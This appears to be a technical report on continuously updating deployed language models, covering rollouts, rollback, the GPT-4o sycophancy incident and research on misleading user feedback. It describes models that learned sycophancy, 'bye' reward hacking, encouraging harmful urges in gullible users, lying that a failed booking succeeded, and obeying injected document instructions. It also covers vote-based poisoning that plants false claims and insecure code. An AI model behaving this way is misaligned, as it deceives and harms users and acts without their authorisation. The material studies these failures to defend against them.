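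The overlap is also useful because the operator can wait after the first server returns and compare its error rate with the others'. If the new version is bad, it has reached only about a tenth of the traffic.

An operator who runs separate vLLM servers behind a load balancer must pause, resume and label each one individually, according to vLLM's documentation. NVIDIA's *RL Implementation Guide* gives the commands to pause a single server, load a numbered checkpoint and resume.

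Broadcasting new weights requires every server in the group to take part at the same time, so it suits pausing all the servers together better than updating them in turn. Direct transfers don't have this restriction. In a test with four servers, Hao and colleagues shut one down twice during training. The trainer kept updating the others, and the missing server received the current weights at the first update after it returned.

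Restarting each server would be much slower than changing its weights in place. Starting a server with a trillion-weight model took 8.8 minutes in LMSYS's test, which would extend the 40 minutes to about two hours. Keeping the weights in memory between restarts reduced the startup time to about half a minute, but a new version has to get into that memory first.

The time it takes to install an update also makes the training data older. Chikhi and colleagues estimate the lag in their system, in training steps, as

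$$\text{lag} \approx Q + \frac{T_{\text{save}} + T_{\text{convert}} + T_{\text{load}} + T_{\text{generate}}}{T_{\text{train}}}$$

where Q is the number of batches waiting for the trainer and each T is the time one stage takes. If a training step takes one minute, every extra minute spent installing weights adds one step of lag.

### Keeping a conversation on one version

A service can reduce switching between versions by sending all of a conversation's messages to the same server, which also lets the server reuse its KV cache. Fireworks supports this with a session label on each request. In the ten-server example, a conversation would then change version when its own server did, instead of switching back and forth. While that server is out of rotation, the load balancer must send its conversations elsewhere. If the load balancer never moves a conversation from the new version to the old one,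 each conversation changes version at most once.

That still doesn't guarantee that a conversation uses a single version from start to finish. To guarantee it, each old server would have to stay in service until its last conversation ended. If conversations can last two hours, draining ten servers one after another could take 20 hours. A company that released a new checkpoint every five hours would start three more updates before the first was complete. It would have to release less often, pay for more spare servers, or let long conversations change version between messages. Adapters avoid this problem because a server can easily keep several versions loaded.

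### Old caches and version labels

The old weights can affect even a conversation that starts after the update. Many services begin every conversation with the same instructions, so the server processes them once and shares the cached result among users. vLLM identifies cached text by its content, not by the weights that processed it. Its documentation advises operators to clear the cache or add a different marker, called a salt, for each version of the weights. SGLang clears its cache by default when it loads new weights.

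Researchers disagree about how much harm an old cache does in the middle of an answer. Rebuilding the cache is easier to justify for standing instructions, because they are usually short compared with a long conversation and the server needs to process them only once per version. Clearing and rebuilding the caches of all open conversations takes more computation.

Operators also need to know which version of the weights generated each part of an answer. vLLM can return a list with each answer showing, for example, that version 7 produced the first 300 tokens and version 8 the rest. The trainer needs this to measure staleness, and support staff need it to trace a complaint. But the operator chooses the version labels and vLLM doesn't check them, so a server that gets new weights without a new label will produce a false record. SGLang can also show which parts of the prompt came from a cache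 computed under older weights. Fireworks records every set of weights a deployment has loaded and when each server finished loading it.

### Going back to the old weights

The quickest way to reverse an update is to keep the old weights in memory until the operator has confirmed that the new ones work. During a rolling replacement, the servers that haven't been updated still have the old weights. If the service needs eight of its ten servers to carry all the traffic and the operator stops after updating three, the other seven aren't enough. The operator has to restore at least one of the three before all of them can be taken out of service.

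Differences can save memory here too, but only if the server saves the old values before overwriting them. In the method of Hu and colleagues, a difference contains new values and their positions, so it can't restore the values it replaced. If the server had saved the old values, it could write them back, much as Ekko's witness servers can. For one update that changes 0.6 percent of a trillion weights, the old values and their positions would take up about 36 gigabytes, compared with two terabytes for a full copy.

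Otherwise, the server has to rebuild the old version. If the last full copy was version 100 and version 118 is bad, the server loads version 100 and applies the next 17 differences to get version 117. Loading a saved checkpoint from disk is simpler, but it takes minutes for a model with a trillion weights. SGLang's documentation recommends it for services that need high availability.

Some software also reverses an update that fails while loading. SGLang's separate program for image and video models restores the original weights if any part of the new model doesn't load, so it never runs a mixture of old and new weights. This safeguard doesn't catch new weights that load correctly but make the model behave badly.

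Some effects of a bad version remain after the server restores the earlier weights. The server must also clear any caches the bad version computed. Open conversations still contain its answers, which the restored model will read as part of the prompt. The trainer has its own copy of the weights, and its queue holds records of the bad version's behaviour. The next release may contain the same fault unless the operator also returns the trainer to an earlier checkpoint and checks those records.

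## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user approval as a reward

In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily (a fault known as sycophancy). OpenAI had trained this version partly on users' ratings, tested it, and tried it on a small group of users before releasing it to everyone, but the fault got past every check. The training was not asynchronous, but the same failure could happen in a service that updates much more often.

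### Five days in April

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. According to Fortune, free users got the old version back before paying customers.

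About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account of the update. The new version complimented users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. This example comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

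The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, though less so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included the March one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't restore an earlier version because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

### How a thumbs-up could weaken another reward

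OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The relative weights of these signals determine what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

Nobody has rated the answers that a model writes during training, so the developer has to use old ratings to score them. The usual method is to train a second model to predict the ratings. OpenAI doesn't say whether it did this. If it did, the scores came from people's reactions to earlier versions, whose answers may have included few examples of extreme flattery.

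According to OpenAI, the new signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes included more recent data and better use of memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately.

Testing each change separately could miss the problem. As a made-up example, suppose the existing rewards favour a frank answer over a flattering one by 0.20, while the thumbs signal and another change each favour the flattering answer by 0.12. The frank answer still scores 0.08 higher with either change alone, but the flattering answer scores 0.04 higher with both, so training makes flattery more likely.

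OpenAI calls this explanation an "early assessment" and published no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries similarly report that OpenAI's teams concluded that training had put too much weight on conversations users liked. However, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer, Aidan McLaughlin, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Some of the flattery may therefore have come from that message rather than the weights, which would help explain why changing the prompt worked so quickly.

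It's also unclear how new the use of ratings was. Commenting on OpenAI's article in the blog post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) was surprised that the company had apparently not trained on ratings in this way before. But in its first account, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as a regular part of teaching its models. The April change may have been a new way of using the ratings, or a greater weight on them.

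### Why the tests and the testers didn't stop it

OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on stored questions, covered mathematics, coding, general chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests, which could block a release, focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users but also covered some high-stakes subjects, such as suicide and health. A model could pass all of these tests and still praise an ordinary person's bad business plan.

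None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written rules for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged it. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but hadn't made that work part of the release process. Its competitor Anthropic developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

The A/B test made the problem look like an improvement. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back each day. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs ratings, among other measures. Training had just rewarded the model for answers that people would rate highly, so good ratings showed that the training had worked but were weak evidence that the answers were better.

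People may also enjoy a compliment the first time and find it irritating after a week. A short test would mostly record the first reaction, which fits OpenAI's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users don't always prefer more flattery, either. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which participants rated a chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable when its instructions made it more sycophantic than usual.

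The last check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Some said the model felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they didn't explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel before release to discuss the sycophancy.

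The difference affects what needed fixing. If nobody had identified the problem, OpenAI mainly needed a better test. If its own specialists had identified it, OpenAI also needed to give them more power to stop a release. In both accounts, the company released the update because users in the A/B test liked it. Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was putting the test results above its testers' judgement.

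### What OpenAI promised and what it has published since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to consider blocking any release over behaviour such as sycophancy or deception, even if the A/B results were good. It would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It would also announce updates it considered subtle and describe their known limitations. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer users a choice of personalities.

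OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with the next default model in August, provides the clearest evidence of change. OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use and made that score part of the training reward. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers became 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users. Training directly on a sycophancy score makes it more likely that the model learned to score well without becoming less sycophantic, so these results need support from outside tests.

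An independent audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), partly confirms them. It used another model to play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 20-turn conversations. In the ordinary chat interface, GPT-4o produced about three times as much harmful behaviour (sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and support for delusions) as GPT-5, weighted by severity. But GPT-5 averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn. The exact ratio is uncertain because the study used 56 conversations, 14 for each combination of model and interface.

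Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o produced nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API, the connection that developers use, as in the chat interface. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. Testing a model outside the finished product can therefore make it look better or worse than it is for users.

OpenAI has announced at least some of its smaller updates. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reports that in August 2025 OpenAI told users it was making GPT-5 warmer, called the changes subtle, and said internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. In October, OpenAI published safety results comparing the 15 August version of the default model with an update released on 3 October. Such information helps outside testers because a model can change while keeping the same name. Kirgis and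 colleagues compared API results for GPT-5 from mid-August and early October. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside support. By October, helpful behaviour was more common by a similar margin.

By June 2026, OpenAI had added another check, described in its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which has a new model respond to earlier conversations. The Decoder reports that in tests with GPT-5 models, the method correctly predicted trends in errors 92 percent of the time. The method is closer to real use than a set of invented questions and doesn't depend on whether users liked the answers. But the people in those conversations were replying to an older model, so a replay can't show how they would react to the new one over several turns.

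The benchmark *FIGS* (2026) still found sycophancy in 27.4 percent of relevant test cases for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A system prompt that told the model to put accuracy first reduced this to 3.1 percent, which suggests that OpenAI's emergency fix in April 2025 was sensible. But the same prompt raised the failure rate on separate test cases for paternalism from 0.9 to 15.5 percent. Across the eight models tested, about half of the new paternalism failures were severe, while nearly all the remaining sycophancy was mild. *FIGS* didn't include GPT-4o, so its results can't show how much OpenAI has improved since April 2025.

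Sycophantic advice may also do less damage on average than its tone suggests. Conlon and Schwardmann studied 30 kinds of decision, from investing money to sharing it. Their standard chatbot offered 63 percent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, yet people with opposite initial leanings ended up closer together when they used it than when they had no chatbot. This average is weak evidence about people in a mental health crisis, the main concern of Kirgis and colleagues.

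OpenAI's most important promise is to block a release if its testers object, even when the numbers look good. Outsiders can't easily check this, because a blocked release may never become public. OpenAI also remained under commercial pressure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

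OpenAI also continued to learn from users through the router that launched with GPT-5, which picks the model that answers each request. OpenAI says it continuously trains the router on signals such as users' preferences, when they switch models, and measured correctness. A router trained on approval could still send people to the model they find most agreeable, but training the router can't make that model more flattering.

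### Two days of monitoring in a five-hour loop

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. Two days of monitoring therefore ended long before the next update was due, and the faulty version had no successors. Cursor could release a new Composer checkpoint every five hours. The number of new checkpoints that a loop completes before anyone acts is

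$$N = \left\lfloor \frac{\text{time to detect the fault}}{\text{time between updates}} \right\rfloor = \left\lfloor \frac{48}{5} \right\rfloor = 9$$

If the trainer kept running during the 24-hour rollback, the total would reach 14.

The first of the nine would learn from conversations with the faulty version. If people rewarded its flattery, the second would learn from conversations with a slightly more flattering model, and so on. Annoyed users would push the model the other way, but the A/B test suggests that approval was more common, at least at first. A release gate like Cursor's would stop the process only if it included a test for sycophancy, and OpenAI's gate did not include one.

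Rolling back would also be harder, because the operator would have to work out which checkpoint first had the fault. With a reliable test, the operator could check the middle checkpoint, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on, finding the first bad one among nine in at most four tests. Without such a test, the operator would have to choose an old version by judgement and discard all later training.

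The case for frequent updates is that each one changes less, so a new fault should be mild when it first reaches users and have fewer possible causes to investigate. Going back one checkpoint loses only a few hours of improvement, whereas OpenAI kept a version it knew to be sycophantic because going back further would have lost too much improvement. Jackson and colleagues make a related argument when they describe attempted reward hacks as bug reports, since a fast update cycle can also deliver the fix within hours.

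Small changes are harder to notice than large ones. Suppose a fault raises the share of flattering answers from 10 to 28 percent. If this happens in one update, an A/B test would need about 80 answers from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If it happens in nine steps of two percentage points, detecting the first step would take about 3,900 answers from each version. A large service can collect that many in minutes, but it would detect the change only if it were already measuring flattery. Users reported the problem in April, but they might not notice a two-point change.

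The March version is some evidence for this concern. OpenAI's leaders were already receiving strange emails that month from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. But the March version's fault was milder than the April version's, and OpenAI did not roll it back. It was still in service after the April version was withdrawn. A fast loop could catch a slow decline by comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older version, but only if the older version was sound.

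To decide between the two arguments, a developer could deliberately reward two copies of a model slightly too much for user approval, by the same amount. One copy would receive all its training in a single large update and the other in many small ones. Volunteers would use both, and a monitoring team would look for the fault without knowing what it was. The developer would record how long the fault went unnoticed in each copy, how many conversations it affected and how long the repair took. It would also have to remove the extra reward partway through and see whether flattery kept increasing in the copy with frequent updates, because users' reactions to flattery might be enough to sustain the increase. Experiments on misleading feedback have tested part of this with simulated users.

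Records from existing services would also help if operators published when each fault began, when someone noticed it and how many checkpoints came in between. OpenAI published nearly all of this for the April update, far more than Cursor did for the two faults in its live loop.

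## Experiments on feedback that misleads the learner

A developer can measure how approval affects a model by training the same model several times and changing only the weight given to approval. OpenAI published no such comparison for GPT-4o, but Meta did for its chatbot, using reactions from real users. Most other experiments on misleading feedback use simulated users, because exposing real people to a model that researchers expect to turn harmful would be hard to justify. None of them took place in a live service with continuous updates, so they give only indirect evidence about whether such a service would spread the harm or catch it sooner.

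### Meta's three weights for approval

Users of Meta's app can leave a heart, called a Love reaction, on an answer, but only about one answer in a thousand gets one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a small model on a million examples to predict hearts, then used its predictions as a reward in training a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. The large model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the highest score. They trained three versions, all with a weight of 0.7 on the reward for helpfulness and 0.3 on the reward for safety.

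| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from real users | Answers containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Each version answered about a million prompts in a live A/B test. The 28 percent gain means about 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. The smaller gain is much less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.7 to 18.7 percent.

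People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so answers containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The model learned to say goodbye whether or not the conversation was over. With the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

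The extra goodbyes probably explain little of the 28 percent increase in hearts. Their share of answers rose by 2.1 percentage points, so even if a goodbye doubled an answer's chance of getting a heart, the increase would add only about 2 percent to the total. Han and colleagues think most of the extra hearts came from the more cheerful tone. The biggest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

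Learning continuously from new user reactions might well have stopped the goodbyes. Meta's predictor stayed fixed while the model trained, so a pointless "bye" kept scoring well. With continuous learning, the training data would soon have included thousands of goodbyes that received no hearts, and the advantage of saying "bye" would have shrunk. New reactions would not have corrected the cheerful tone in the same way, because people really did reward it.

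### Two gullible users in a hundred

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when some users reward harmful answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in rounds. In each round, the latest model talked to simulated users, another language model gave thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on the users' behalf, and training on those ratings produced the next model. This is close to training a deployed model on feedback from its users, except that all the conversations were about situations chosen for their risk.

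In one set of conversations, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as taking drugs. Gullible users gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged these urges. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them, although it had started with ordinary safety training. When only 2 percent of users were gullible, it learned to encourage those users and kept giving everyone else sensible advice.

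The policy gradient helps explain why 2 percent was enough. Suppose encouragement earns 1 from a gullible user and −1 from anyone else. If the model had to answer everyone in the same way, the average reward for encouragement would be

$$0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times (-1) = -0.96$$

and training would suppress it. But the model chooses its answer according to what the user has written. In conversations that contain signs of gullibility, only gullible users give ratings, so the average reward is 1. The other 98 percent never vote on those conversations. With fewer gullible users, the model has fewer examples to learn from, but the reward still points in the same direction.

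The simulated users' descriptions made them easy to tell apart, though the result held even when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible. In another test, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error, and the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data. Filtering out conversations that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful worked better in some cases. In the booking test, however, the model stopped lying and began discouraging people from travelling, which the filter was less likely to flag.

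Larger models, up to Gemma 2 with 27 billion weights, developed similar behaviour in the simulations. The largest uncertainty is how often real people behave like the simulated ones. The GPT-4o update later showed that real users can rate flattery highly, but it did not show that a model had singled out vulnerable people.

As with flattery, frequent updates would probably make this failure worse, because the people affected approve of the answers and won't report them. But a general-purpose service would have far fewer of these conversations in each round than the experiment did, so the failure might develop more slowly.

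### Votes that plant false information

Some users mislead a model on purpose. Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay in 2016 for people aged 18 to 24, and it soon posted racist messages and denied the Holocaust. According to the BBC's *Tay*, Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours, apologized, and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". That explanation does not cover how their messages changed Tay's behaviour, so the case offers little evidence about training on ratings.

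In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker with an ordinary account, who can write prompts and vote on answers but can't write the answers or access the training system. They trained Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 rated answers. The attacker rated 200 of these, and the rest came from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users.

On multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the model chose the attacker's false claim up to 65 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent before. It rarely repeated the claim in response to open questions, doing so in only 16 percent of answers even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were malicious. Insecure code was easier to promote and appeared in 60 percent of open-ended programming answers after just 200 malicious votes. The model presumably knew both safe and unsafe ways to write that code, so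 the votes only had to make the unsafe way more likely.

Honest votes did little to weaken the attack. With 100 malicious votes among about 10,000 honest ones, the model chose false financial news 73 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for a model trained without malicious votes. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the malicious votes all push the model in one direction, while honest votes are mostly about other subjects and don't counteract them. The attack had much less effect with a different training method, where the false claim appeared in 11 percent of multiple-choice answers and 5 percent of open ones.

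Under these conditions, one user could plant false information for everyone, but would need to cast hundreds of votes that the operator accepted without checking. The experiment used small open models and a single round of training. If training ran continuously, a successful attack would reach other users within hours, and the attacker could see whether it had worked and try again. The operator would have fewer new votes to search after each update, but this would help only if it noticed the change.

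### Losing the habit of refusing

A model can also become less safe when nobody gives it bad feedback. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that improve by practising or by saving notes on past tasks. In one experiment, a model invented programming problems for itself and trained on its attempts to solve them. The researchers tested its safety every ten steps over 200 steps, and its score gradually declined.

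Saved notes had a larger effect. An agent built on the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder worked through ordinary programming tasks and wrote down strategies that had helped. Before it had these notes, it refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code and produced working harmful code for 0.6 percent. With the notes in its prompt and its weights unchanged, it refused 54.4 percent and produced working harmful code for 20.6 percent.

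Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found that seven models became less safe when they used notes saved only from harmless tasks. GPT-4o carried out 37 percent of harmful web requests without notes and 51 percent with them. When the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, it carried out 38 percent, so the longer prompt didn't cause the increase. The notes described how to complete tasks but almost never when to stop, and retrieving more of them for each task made the agents less safe.

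Zhao and colleagues kept some agents learning for more than 800 steps, and the agents' safety continued to worsen. This is some of the most direct evidence that a feedback loop can compound harm, although the learning changed the agents' notes rather than their weights.

A single good rating can also mislead an agent. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten rounds with ten questions. It behaved well until round 50 and badly by round 60. Between those rounds, it gave a customer an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. Saved notes take effect with the next task, so a mistake like this can spread immediately. In weight training, the same rating would be one record in a batch, although OpenClaw-RL's batches contain only 16 records.

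### Thanking an agent for following instructions

*Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenClaw-RL and the skill-writing part of MetaClaw for vulnerability to indirect prompt injection. Agents often read emails and documents written by other people. These may contain instructions, and the attack succeeds if the agent obeys one that its user didn't authorize.

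During training, a simulated user asked the agent to read a document and complete the task described in it, then thanked the agent. In the test, the user asked only what was in a new document, which again ended with a request, such as creating a file or adding a colleague to a chat channel. The attack succeeded if the agent carried out the request, which a program checked. The table gives the average attack success rate over five kinds of task, before and after training.

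| Model | OpenClaw-RL | MetaClaw skills |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.2% → 46.5% | 4.7% → 53.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not tested | 11.0% → 38.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.2% → 18.5% | 1.3% → 19.2% |
| Inkling-Small | 3.0% → 6.0% | 2.2% → 16.2% |

MetaClaw's skills came from only 12 conversations, all legitimate. The user's thanks rewarded the action but didn't show that it was right only because the user had asked for it. One of the resulting skills was an instruction to carry out each instruction in a file once, and it didn't mention checking whether the user wanted that. In a further test, an agent with MetaClaw skills added an outsider to a confidential channel in all six attempts, while the untrained agent never did.

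Wang, Liu and colleagues checked the cause by changing the training conversations for Qwen3.8-27B. After training on the usual 12 conversations, attacks succeeded 35.8 percent of the time. Adding 12 in which the user asked for the contents of a document that contained no request left the rate almost unchanged, at 35.0 percent. When the documents in the added conversations did contain a request and the user thanked the agent for not acting on it, the rate fell to 5.8 percent.

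The results vary widely around the averages. With OpenClaw-RL, attacks became more successful in 8 of 15 combinations of model and task. For Qwen3.8-27B creating a file, the success rate with MetaClaw's skills was 0 percent in the main test, 35.8 percent in the test of causes and 97.5 percent in a test of a defence. The outcome evidently depends on which lessons the skill writer happens to draw, or on details of the setup. The experiments also used simulated services and a short, repetitive series of requests, so they can't show how quickly the problem would appear in months of varied use.

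The change could be sudden. On one task, the success rate for GPT-OSS-120B under OpenClaw-RL was 27.5 percent after 24 updates and 75 percent after 32. A security test before the first release would have missed this change. Testing at every update could have stopped it early, but neither project describes doing this.

### Filtering the feedback

None of these experiments weighted users' feedback by how reliable it had been in the past. Those weights would be hard to calculate for a chatbot because each answer usually has only one reader, so there are no other ratings to compare against to identify unreliable users. The gullible users in the simulations also rated consistently, so a system that gave more weight to consistent users would favor them.

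Limiting votes from each account has better support, because Hillel and colleagues found that the number of malicious votes mattered more than their share of all votes. If the trainer counted at most five votes per account, an attacker would need 40 accounts to get 200 votes counted. The limit would not reduce the harm from gullible users, who each need to vote only a few times.

Filtering by content has had mixed results. Han and colleagues found that their model for predicting when users would leave a heart penalized proper refusals, since people seldom leave one when a chatbot turns them down. Removing the training examples that caused this helped only marginally, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward. The safety score still fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts.

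Another option is to train on corrections. Kleine Buening and colleagues use users' follow-up messages, and Dong and colleagues use the code that programmers finally keep. A programmer has a reason to get the code right, but a user who wants flattery can ask for it in a follow-up message as easily as they can reward it with a thumbs-up.

Showing the model both sides of a distinction worked best. The conversations that rewarded the agent for not acting on an unauthorized request removed most of the damage, and the agent still learned the task. Zhao and colleagues found that storing notes about refused requests kept agents safer but made them refuse more harmless requests.

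Training an agent on its own failures can also reduce them. In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026), this reduced an agent's compliance with requests for help with fraud from 75 to 14.1 percent. In an email test, injected instructions still succeeded 56.2 percent of the time, down from 84 percent.

### Tests that users' approval can't influence

A fixed set of tests can reveal misbehavior only if it includes the situation in which the model misbehaves. When 2 percent of users were gullible, the model that Williams and colleagues trained scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because the test questions contained no signs of a gullible user. Adding safety examples to the training data improved some scores, but the model still gave harmful advice. In the experiments on planted information, scores on a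 test of general knowledge barely changed.

An operator who tests only how useful an agent is may release an update without noticing that the agent takes unauthorized actions. After MetaClaw's training, GPT-OSS-20B delivered 97.5 percent of the email summaries that users asked for, up from 44.2 percent, but it also added someone to a channel without permission in 62.5 percent of those conversations.

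The operator would catch more with paired tests, such as giving the model the same document twice, once with the user's permission to carry out the request in it and once without. Wang, Liu and colleagues measured this difference for GPT-OSS-120B on one task. Before training with OpenClaw-RL, the model carried out the request 64.7 percent of the time with permission and 8.8 percent without. After training, both figures were 100 percent. The operator could also request the same advice for a confident user and for a dependent one.

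### Smaller updates and separate adapters

Limiting how far each update can move the model is easy, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Meta penalized its model for drifting too far from its starting version, and the model still learned to say goodbye. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) compared a small learner with and without a cap on its updates. The gap between its performance on familiar and unfamiliar data was 0.030 with the cap and 0.058 without, but the margins of error, 0.034 and 0.037, were too large to show a real difference.

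In a continuous loop, small changes can add up, so the limit would have to apply to the distance from a fixed, trusted version. Such a limit would eventually prevent useful learning too, unless the operator chose a new trusted version from time to time.

Giving each user a separate LoRA adapter would be the most direct protection against planted information, because one person's votes would no longer change the model for everyone. But it could make manipulation worse, because a gullible user would supply all the feedback for their own adapter, while gullible users together supplied 2 percent of the feedback for the shared model. Williams and colleagues expected the harm to increase for this reason but didn't test it. The operator would also have to check thousands of adapters instead of one model.

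Experiments on memory partly support this concern. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports that agents with harmless memories of their users were generally easier to persuade into harmful behaviour than agents without memories. The effect was largest when the agents stored detailed records and smallest when they stored more abstract ones.

### Keeping what is needed to undo an update

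An operator can delete a bad skill, but has to find it first. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested automatic checks for bad skills in agents that had learned from a mixture of harmful and harmless tasks. In one example, a user had an agent write a script that sent private settings to an outside address, then had it save the script as the standard procedure. The agent later followed that procedure for someone who had asked only for the standard setup.

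The SafeEvolve system has one language model check each new skill and another remove the dangerous parts. It records where every skill came from and what happened when the agent used it, and retires skills that keep causing harm. In new sessions with only harmless requests, the rate of harmful behaviour fell from 21.3 to 4.0 percent. The agent also became less useful in those sessions, because the repairs sometimes removed steps it needed. A second version first tries each repaired skill on a few harmless tasks, and keeps the original so that the operator can restore it. This version reduced harmful behaviour by 16 percentage points and kept usefulness within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent's.

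Undoing one part of a weight update is harder, and none of these experiments attempted it. Suppose an operator at version 150 discovers malicious votes in the batch that produced version 120. If it had kept the version 119 checkpoint, every training record and the account behind each vote, it could restore version 119 and repeat the 31 later updates without those votes. The later records would still come from models that the bad votes had influenced, so the trainer would need the token probabilities those models originally assigned to correct for the difference between them and the retrained models. It would also have to discard any answers that repeated the false information.

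## Approving changes in advance: US medical device rules and the EU AI Act

A safety test provides direct evidence only about the checkpoint tested. Once an operator releases a new checkpoint, the old result is indirect evidence about the model in use, and it gets weaker with each update. Regulators of medical devices have the same problem. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. To make a significant change, a manufacturer generally has to apply again.

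For software that learns, this could mean a new application for every set of weights. Lawmakers in the US and the EU have tried to avoid that by letting manufacturers include some future changes in the first assessment.

### The FDA's change control plans

Congress gave the FDA this power in December 2022. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts:

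- The description of modifications lists each planned change and its purpose.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. It includes the results a new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

In the FDA's 2025 webinar *Final Guidance*, officials added that the impact assessment should cover the combined effect of all the changes as well as the effect of each one. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows why, since its changes had looked beneficial when the company tested them separately.

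The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer with an authorized plan has to follow that plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), two lawyers who summarized the guidance, stress that the exemption covers only changes specified in the plan. A significant change that is missing from the plan, or that departs from the protocol, will probably need a new application. If the manufacturer releases the change without one, the FDA can seize the device or ask a court to stop its sale.

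### A patient monitor that retrains

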